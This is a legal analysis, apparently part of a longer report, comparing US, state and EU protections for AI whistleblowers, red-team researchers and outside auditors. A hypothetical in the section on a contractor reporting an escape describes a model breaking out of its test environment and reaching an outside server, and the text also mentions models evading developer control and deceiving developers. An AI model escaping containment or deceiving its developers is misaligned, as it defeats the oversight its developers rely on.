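The leading American case is *Thompson v. North American Stainless, LP*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Eric Thompson and his fiancée, Miriam Regalado, both worked for North American Stainless. In February 2003 a federal agency notified the company that Regalado had filed a charge of sex discrimination. Three weeks later the company fired Thompson. He sued under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, saying the company had fired him to punish her. The lower courts rejected his claim, and the appeals court reasoned that he had not done anything the law protected.

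The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. At that stage of the case, the justices had to assume that Thompson's account of the motive was true. They first asked whether firing him was unlawful retaliation against Regalado. Title VII forbids an employer to do anything that could well deter a reasonable worker from filing or supporting a discrimination complaint. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a reasonable worker obviously might keep quiet if she knew her fiancé would be fired. The test is objective, so an employer is not liable merely because one employee is unusually anxious.

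The justices found it harder to decide whether Thompson himself could sue. They refused to let everyone harmed by a violation sue, because that would include shareholders if the share price fell after the company illegally fired a valuable worker. Instead, they required a plaintiff's interests to fall within the "zone of interests" that the law protects. Thompson qualified because he was an employee and because the company had harmed him deliberately, as a way of harming Regalado. The ruling came nearly eight years after his dismissal, and it only allowed him to continue his case.

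*Thompson* would not directly help the fiancé of an engineer who warned that a model could escape control, because Title VII covers only complaints about discrimination at work. Lawyers could ask courts to read other whistleblower laws as the Supreme Court read Title VII in *Thompson*, but the outcome would depend on each law's wording.

### California and the federal bill

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee", someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect relatives or other associates. It addresses colleagues only indirectly, in that a judge deciding whether to temporarily stop retaliation must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees.

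LawAI, a legal research group, criticizes SB 53 for leaving out family members. An older state law that SB 53 leaves in force partly fills this gap. Section 1102.5(h) of the *California Code, Labor Code* bars employers from retaliating against an employee because a family member made a report protected by that section.

The older law, section 1102.5, protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. If an engineer reports that her employer broke SB 53, the company is barred from firing her husband, who also works there, because of her report. If she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, SB 53 may protect her, but her husband appears to have no protection under either law. Section 1102.5(h) also doesn't cover a friend on her team or a relative who isn't an employee.

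The version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that six U.S. senators introduced in 2025 covered current and former employees and independent contractors but did not mention relatives or associates. It banned retaliation in the "terms and conditions" of the reporter's own work. Title VII's ban on retaliation has no such limit, and the justices relied on that in *Thompson*. A reporter's lawyer could point out that the bill also forbids "indirect" retaliation, but a court might well decide that firing the reporter's husband leaves the terms of her own job unchanged.

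### Who counts as an associate?

North American Stainless objected that protection for third parties has no clear boundary. It argued that if the law protected a complainant's fiancé, it might also have to protect a girlfriend, a close friend or a trusted co-worker, and an employer would run a legal risk whenever it dismissed anyone who knew a complainant. The objection is especially strong in AI safety, a small field in which many people have worked or lived together.

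The justices acknowledged this but refused to set a fixed list of protected relationships. They expected that firing a close family member would almost always meet the test and that a milder reprisal against an acquaintance almost never would. Cases in between would depend on the circumstances.

A closed list, such as California's "family member", is easier to apply. A reporter can check it before deciding to speak, and a company knows which dismissals need extra care. But anyone who wants to apply pressure can target someone the list omits, such as a best friend or a former supervisor. Thompson might have fallen outside California's rule, since he and Regalado were engaged but not married. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan advise governments against listing possible targets when they define transnational repression, because a list can accidentally exclude vulnerable people.

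Much of the objection is answered by requiring associates to show that the company acted against them because of the report. A company that dismisses a reporter's friend for poor work can produce the records, and one that didn't know about the friendship can't have acted on it. The harm must also be serious enough to deter a reasonable person from reporting, which rules out trivial complaints. The drawback is that associates have to prove what a manager knew and intended, and reporters can't be sure in advance that their associates would succeed.

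In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) combine the two approaches. They would protect a reporter's close relatives and co-workers when action against them would reasonably dissuade the reporter. This would cover the friend on the engineer's team, but not a friend who worked elsewhere.

A list of relationships might do more good if courts used it to decide who has to prove the motive rather than who may sue. Any associate could then bring a claim by proving causation, but courts would presume retaliation if the associate was a partner, a close relative or an immediate colleague. The company could still rebut the presumption by showing an independent reason. In the illustrative calculation, if this raised the relatives' chance of winning from one half to nine in ten, the average remaining loss would fall from 110 to 62, and the reporter would speak.

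## Which laws protect people who report AI safety incidents?

Legal protection for people who report AI safety incidents depends on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, includes protections written for the staff of advanced AI developers. New York and the European Union rely on general whistleblower laws. The United States has no federal equivalent for private AI companies, although a bipartisan bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

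A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Every law sets conditions, and a reporter who does not meet one can lose her protection even if her warning was correct. The last column of the table describes the federal bill, which is not law.

| | California SB 53 | New York Labor Law, section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
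|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees of frontier developers who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, applicants, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What may they report? | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | An actual or very likely breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | A security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
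| To whom? | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying the employer | The company's channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act |
| What must they prove? | Reasonable cause for the belief, and that the report contributed to the penalty | A reasonable belief, and that the employer acted because of the report | Reasonable grounds for the belief, a report and some harm; the court then presumes retaliation | A reasonable belief, and that the report contributed to the penalty |
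| What remedy follows? | Court orders to stop retaliation, attorney's fees and other state remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages in the worst cases | Full compensation and interim relief, with details left to each country | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other losses and legal costs |

### California's two classes of employee

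California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, though other companies may have passed that threshold since with newer models.

California's older law, section 1102.5, protects reports of lawbreaking, so any employee of such a company may report a suspected breach of SB 53. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who knows that her company has ignored its framework can therefore report this as a violation of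 the law, which she could not have done in 2025.

Only "covered employees", those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. The danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

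- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This list does not include cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large, or harm from lawful federal government activity.

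Nobody can be sure yet who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. In the law's employment provisions, critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that causes loss of property. LawAI points out that this could extend coverage to everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer deciding whether to report would have to guess which reading a court will adopt.

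An earlier version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between September 2 and September 5 narrowed both the group of people the bill protected and the list of dangers it covered. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

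Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. The concern about abuse is reasonable, since a company has to spend money defending itself against even a baseless claim. The concern about secrets is weaker because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to newspapers, and exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about a danger would not be making the company's methods public.

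Wiener called SB 53 a bold step because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws had done this for years, and that they also protected contractors. But the newspaper overstated SB 53's limits in a comparison that listed it as offering no protection before harm occurs. Covered employees may report a danger that results from a risk, and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. Under the law's definition, most critical safety incidents do require death, injury or other harm, but that definition only determines which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report.

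Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, objected that a reporter would need "a crystal ball" to know that a flaw could cause so much damage. The law's standard is somewhat lower, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it. But she still has to judge whether a flaw in a new kind of system could kill more than 50 people, and LawAI expects the uncertainty to keep some people quiet. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a catastrophic danger that has not yet caused an incident. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch similarly argue that the law leaves employees with the greater moral responsibility for disclosing the risks.

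### New York's older law and its new enforcers

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. LawAI says the danger can include significant harm to a single person. The state extended the law to former employees and independent contractors in 2022.

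The main restriction is that people must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably fear that the employer would destroy evidence, or if the danger is serious and imminent. An engineer who reports a slow-moving danger to the government without first trying to notify her employer could lose her protection for that report.

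The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. The act relies on section 740 to protect the developers' staff, but it will give them more to report because concealing an incident will break state law.

On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged people who knew of dangerous or possibly illegal conduct in AI development to contact her office, as Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. They can report anonymously through an online portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). LawAI had criticized California for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality to people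 who report to the state.

New York Attorney General Letitia James could already use the state's data security law, federal law on computer hacking and her general civil authority, among other powers, according to Mondaq. In November, without waiting for the RAISE Act, she created a unit to enforce AI safety laws and supply technical expertise to other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Officials need that expertise because they can't do much with a report about a model's training if they don't understand it.

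The call for tips did not change who has legal protection. Someone in Texas can use the portal, but probably can't use New York's employment law against a Texas employer. New York law may also protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, even though the attorney general would have nothing to enforce.

### The European Union and the AI Office

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act, starting on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act, mainly the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, but it proposed no change to Article 87.

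That same month the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, call it the first in the world to specialize in AI. For the channel's first eight months, the directive did not protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act as such, although it already covered some reports that fell under EU rules on subjects such as privacy and product safety.

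The directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53 does, including self-employed contractors and the staff of suppliers. It protects only reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, so a safety researcher can often describe an ignored danger as a breach of the duty to reduce systemic risks.

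The EU is also the only one of the four to protect some disclosures to the press. A whistleblower may go public if she has told the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. This resembles the fourth demand of the *Right to Warn* letter. Ganz and Koch don't recommend such a rule for American laws because it would be unprecedented there. Their reason is about what American lawmakers would accept, not whether the European rule is better.

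Authorities have to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond on the substance within three months. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their internal channels and to report to their directors every quarter, but it sets no deadline for the state to reply.

The directive's main limitation for AI is geographic, because most leading developers employ most of their researchers in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but a European court may have no power over her dismissal in California. It is also doubtful whether American law would protect her, because the AI Office is neither a federal authority nor the California attorney general.

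### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover far more employers than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It would protect a contractor who works on a hospital's AI system as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

The bill borrows the standard of "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted this standard to require a catastrophe before someone can speak up. The bill also adds danger to national security, which New York's law does not mention.

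The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which it defines as a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That is slightly narrower than protecting anyone who reports such a danger, which is how supporters often describe the bill. Suppose an engineer tells Congress about a dangerous model that her company has already shut down and is investigating. The company could argue that it responded appropriately and that she had no reasonable basis to think otherwise. The bill also protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" (lapses that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI) regardless of how the company responded. Congress could close the gap by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers in the same way.

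Under the federal bill, a reporter would first complain to the Labor Department. If it issued no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, usually out of public view. SB 53 has no such rule on contracts, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the rule among the federal bill's advantages.

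The bill generally allows up to six years to sue, or three from when the reporter learned the important facts. But the reporter must first complain to the Labor Department, and for that step the bill adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives people only 90 days. Unless Congress writes in a different limit, an engineer who spends six months looking for a new job before she calls a lawyer may be too late.

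Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version the same day. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

Grassley then tried two faster ways to enact these protections. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues count contractor protection as an improvement in the amendment, but the original bill already included it. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5,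 according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The defense bill was also unfinished. In mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate version had only cleared a committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers were still discussing additions to the final text in the second half of November, but those described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concerned chip exports. If the final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment and the separate bill doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. The change won't necessarily hurt the bill, which has sponsors in both parties, but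 Grassley will lose the committee chairmanship that gave him some of his influence.

### The Great American AI Act and the risk to state laws

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft, the Grassley bill and the defense amendment all protect people who reasonably believe what they report, allow reports inside and outside the company, and ban agreements that force future disputes into arbitration. They praise the draft more cautiously than the other two.

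The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July but did not reach the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. According to PolicyRisk, it includes a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. This would help officials learn about incidents, but would not by itself stop a company from firing the person who reports one. It is unclear which successor bill, if any, will include the draft's ban on retaliation.

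The FRONTIER Act could also weaken the protection that Californians have now. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If it overrode those parts of SB 53, California employees would lose the law's protection for reporting breaches of them. SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic danger might survive, depending on the final wording. General laws such as New York's section 740 would be less likely to be overridden, since they were not written for AI developers.

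Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Proving the danger and the motive

A reporter has to prove both that she had an adequate basis for her warning and that what the company did to her was connected to the warning.

All four laws require an employee's belief to be reasonable but not necessarily correct. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig prefers a lower standard of good faith. That standard would protect an honest employee who made a careless mistake. SB 53 requires good faith to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly,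 have her identity leak, and have no claim under SB 53 because her honest concern was not reasonable enough.

Ganz and Koch accept the reasonable-belief standard, judged by what someone with similar expertise would think in the same position. That seems a better compromise than a good-faith standard, which would be simpler for the reporter but would force companies to keep tolerating accusations that any competent colleague could have quickly corrected. The law could instead require companies to let people ask basic questions without penalty before they make a report.

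SB 53 is strongest on the second point, the company's motive. The employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill adopts the same two steps.

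A company might dismiss a safety engineer three weeks after she reports a danger and say, truthfully, that she had missed deadlines. If her manager mentioned the report in an email about whether to keep her, she has probably met her burden of proof. The burden would then shift to the company, which would need something like a record of dismissing other engineers who had missed as many deadlines. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose. Devin Kim can't use SB 53 against xAI because it dismissed him before the law took effect, but California's older law shifts the burden in a similar way.

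Ganz and Koch want to make retaliation even easier for employees to prove. They propose that courts presume it whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for certain other complaints. The presumption would help employees whose managers leave no emails showing their motives. It would also encourage an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work to find something to report first, so the company needs a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

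### Contracts that forbid people to speak

Exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 would now be partly illegal in California. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects. It also may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking under the older law.

These bans protect only reports to the attorney general or a manager. A company could still ask departing staff never to criticize it in public, and an engineer who signed such an agreement could not safely talk to a journalist about a dangerous model. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from canceling a departing employee's vested equity. It mentions equity only to provide that a fall in its value is not "loss of property". This probably means that a falling share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion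 threshold for a catastrophe, though the San Francisco Public Press took it to limit what a whistleblower could recover.

The federal bill, by contrast, would not forbid companies to write gagging clauses, but no clause could waive the rights the bill creates. That protects a former employee who knows the law or has a good lawyer, but someone who reads only the contract may still believe she has to keep quiet. An outright ban with a notice to staff would work better. SB 53 requires such a notice, either posted in the workplace or sent to each covered employee every year.

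The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher may not qualify if they send officials a company's training records to prove a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch want immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure.

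### Whether the remedies are large enough

California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold SB 53 uses to define a large developer. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking its transparency rules, so the maximum fine for hiding an incident is a hundred times the maximum for firing the person who revealed it.

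A lawsuit by the employee is the greater threat to a company, but Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI reads the law as carrying over the Labor Code's existing remedies, and the act does state that its remedies add to those in other state laws. LawAI's reading seems more natural, but a company with a large legal budget could contest it for a long time.

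The most valuable remedy in SB 53 may be a fast court order to stop retaliation. An employee can ask a judge for one if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. An engineer who keeps her job during the case also keeps her salary, her vesting equity and any work visa tied to the job.

Back pay awards depend heavily on whether courts count equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earning the median gets half her pay in equity and is out of work for a year. If a court counted only her salary, double back pay under the federal bill would come to $557,000, which would just replace the salary and equity she lost. If it also counted equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think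 courts would probably include equity in some form, but they want the law to make this explicit.

They also recommend fines set as a share of revenue and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. Managers would take criminal liability seriously, but it could also make them afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained, even for poor work. A less drastic proposal would give foreign workers temporary permission to stay in the country while they pursue a plausible claim. None of the American laws or bills compared here offers that permission.

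Another of their recommendations concerns people whose job is to find faults. An employer may argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job, not whistleblowing. California's older law rules out that argument for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, even though nearly everyone it covers is paid to look for risks.

### A contractor reports an escape

Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco hires a contractor for a year to attack its models to find weaknesses. During a hacking test, a model breaks out of its sealed test environment and reaches an outside server, but does no damage. The contractor tells her manager, who decides to deal with it after the product launch. Three days later she reports the escape to California's attorney general, and the company ends her contract.

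**California.** SB 53 protects employees, so the company will say a contractor who tests its models has no claim. LawAI thinks she could argue that she is an employee if she works full-time and long-term. California's general employment test helps her, because it treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business, but the employment test has many exceptions.

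Even if she wins that argument, her report must still concern something the law covers. Evading the developer's control is one of the three forms of catastrophic incident, but she must have reasonable cause to think that the danger could reach the level of 50 casualties or $1 billion. One visit to one server may not be enough. It is also unclear whether the company failed to report an incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Even then, the company would have 15 days to report, and she went to the state after three. Her best chance is to find that the manager's delay broke the company's published safety framework, because any employee may report that.

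**New York.** The same contractor would be in a much better position in Manhattan, because Section 740 protects individual contractors and she told her manager first. She would need to show that she reasonably believed the escape posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A model that can break into outside computers may well meet that test, particularly if it could reach a hospital or a power company. Her claim would not fail just because the escape had caused no damage so far.

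**The European Union.** In Paris, the directive would protect her as a contractor if she reported to a French authority or the AI Office. An escape that caused no harm is probably not a "serious incident" under the AI Act, but the manager's delay could be a failure to reduce a systemic risk. The company might argue that the relevant duties did not yet apply to an unreleased model, but she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that they did. The court would presume that the company ended her contract because of the report.

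If Congress had passed the federal bill, it would protect her anywhere in the country. The manager's decision to wait looks like a failure to respond to a danger. If the company had started repairs that afternoon, she could still argue that the escape revealed a security vulnerability, because a model that can leave its test environment might also be able to copy its weights somewhere others could take them.

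Her protection depends as much on whom she tells as on where she is. If she had called an outside evaluator instead of the attorney general, none of SB 53, New York's law or the federal bill would clearly have protected her, even if the evaluator was best able to judge how dangerous the escape was.

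## What legal protection do outside auditors have?

Whistleblower laws mostly prohibit employers from punishing their own workers. An AI auditor usually faces pressure from a client, or from a company that never hired it and dislikes what it published. A developer that stops inviting an evaluator after a bad finding hasn't fired an employee. The evaluator can sue if the developer breached their contract, but merely declining to sign another contract isn't a breach.

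California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further. All three regulate how auditors behave, but none forbids companies from threatening auditors. American law has forbidden such threats against auditors of public companies' accounts for more than twenty years.

### When whistleblower law reaches a contractor

Laws that cover contractors help individuals who test models under their own names. New York's section 740 protects these contractors, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too. California's SB 53 doesn't, but the experts who advised Governor Gavin Newsom in November 2026 recommended extending the state's protections to contractors and former employees. These laws do little for organizations such as METR or Apollo, because they are business partners rather than workers.

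The evaluator's own staff are in a different position because they have an employer. The leading case on people like them is *Lawson v. FMR*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds counted as public companies but had no employees of their own. Lawson complained that the funds' expenses were overstated, and Zang complained that a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was inaccurate. Both said their employers retaliated against them.

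The plaintiffs sued under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law passed after the Enron fraud. It forbids public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee" who reports suspected fraud. The employers argued that this meant only employees of the public company. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that it also covered a contractor's employees. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that staff at Enron's outside firms, including its auditor Arthur Andersen, had faced retaliation from their own employers when they tried to expose misconduct. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

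Suppose a researcher at an evaluation firm tells the SEC that a listed AI developer misled investors about a model's safety. If her own firm fires her to keep the client, she can rely on *Lawson*. If the developer drops the firm instead, section 806 probably does not protect the firm, because it covers retaliation against employees in the terms of their employment. Her report must also concern fraud or a breach of SEC rules to be protected, so section 806 would not cover a report that a model is dangerous if the developer had told investors the truth about it.

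European law comes closer to protecting the firm. The EU's Whistleblower Directive counts blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation, and it extends protection to the organization that a reporter works for. If an evaluator's employee in Paris reported a breach of the AI Act to the authorities and the developer then canceled the evaluator's contract, the employee and the evaluator might both have a claim. But protection requires a report that the directive recognizes, so an unwelcome finding that the evaluator gives to its client or publishes as ordinary research may not qualify.

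### Safe harbors for testing

Researchers who test a released model without the developer's help have no contract to lose, but they usually have to accept terms of use that may forbid the tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper asked developers to promise to protect good-faith safety research from both legal action and account suspension.

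Under the legal promise, a company would agree not to sue researchers over good-faith safety research. To qualify, researchers would have to follow the company's published rules for disclosing flaws, which typically require them to warn the company before publishing and to leave other people's data alone. The company should not be the only judge of good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Anthropic and Meta had reserved the sole right to judge it in their existing policies.

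The technical promise is meant to keep researchers from losing their accounts. Developers suspend users who appear to be misusing a model, and a researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same requests as someone who wants to make one. A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account has been suspended. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. Companies could also explain each suspension and offer a fair appeal.

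Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Several already promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as a way into the company's servers. Those promises generally didn't cover research on what the models would say or do. OpenAI widened its promise to include model safety research after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, though the promise's exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

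Companies still decide for themselves what legal protection to offer. Some, including Anthropic, have run programs that pay outsiders to defeat a model's safeguards and legally protect participants who follow the program's rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programs for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to waive conflicting terms of use and not to take legal action over good-faith testing of its own systems. OpenAI's policy covers more people than an invitation-only program, but OpenAI can change it.

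*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's own advisers, said that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" and supported a safe harbor, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). The legislature took up the report's call for independent evaluation in 2026 but put no safe harbor in either of its auditor laws.

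Even a generous safe harbor binds only the company that grants it. It can't stop a hospital from suing over a test that reached its network, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but the policy is about security flaws and may not cover tests for deception or racial bias. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt such research on AI from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' main obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from that rule.

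### What California's two laws require

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets up a register that auditors must join. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, starting January 1, 2029. The term covers only audits done on behalf of someone else that examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative would apparently not need to register.

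Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not audit their own work. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for a year after the audit ended. Without the extension, an auditor can write a lenient report and start working for the company the next month, provided nobody discussed the job before the audit ended.

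AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. This would make a common form of pressure easier to see, since the auditor would have to report that a developer had withheld its training records, for example. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, not to the public. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for ten years, which helps it defend an honest finding but leaves more for a hostile litigant to demand.

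AB 1405 also forbids auditors to retaliate against their own employees, which closes the same gap that *Lawson* closed. If a junior employee tells the attorney general that her boss softened a finding to please a client, the boss may not punish her, because softening the finding would breach the auditor's duty to exercise impartial judgment. The state could then remove the auditor from the register, but the client who demanded the change would not have broken any rule in AB 1405.

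SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), similarly requires the Government Operations Agency, which runs both systems, to consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the companies it assesses in its operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free of their control. An IVO may charge a company market rates but may not agree to any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but not an unspoken understanding that the company will rehire a friendly IVO.

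The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to hire an IVO. Its main attraction for companies is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to get an audit, but also to look for an auditor who is unlikely to find many problems.

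Neither law forbids a company from threatening an auditor, cutting off its access or suing it over a finding. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, acknowledged part of the problem when she told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Her law manages that conflict by restricting the evaluator, who usually has less power than the company.

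### The governor's order and the November recommendations

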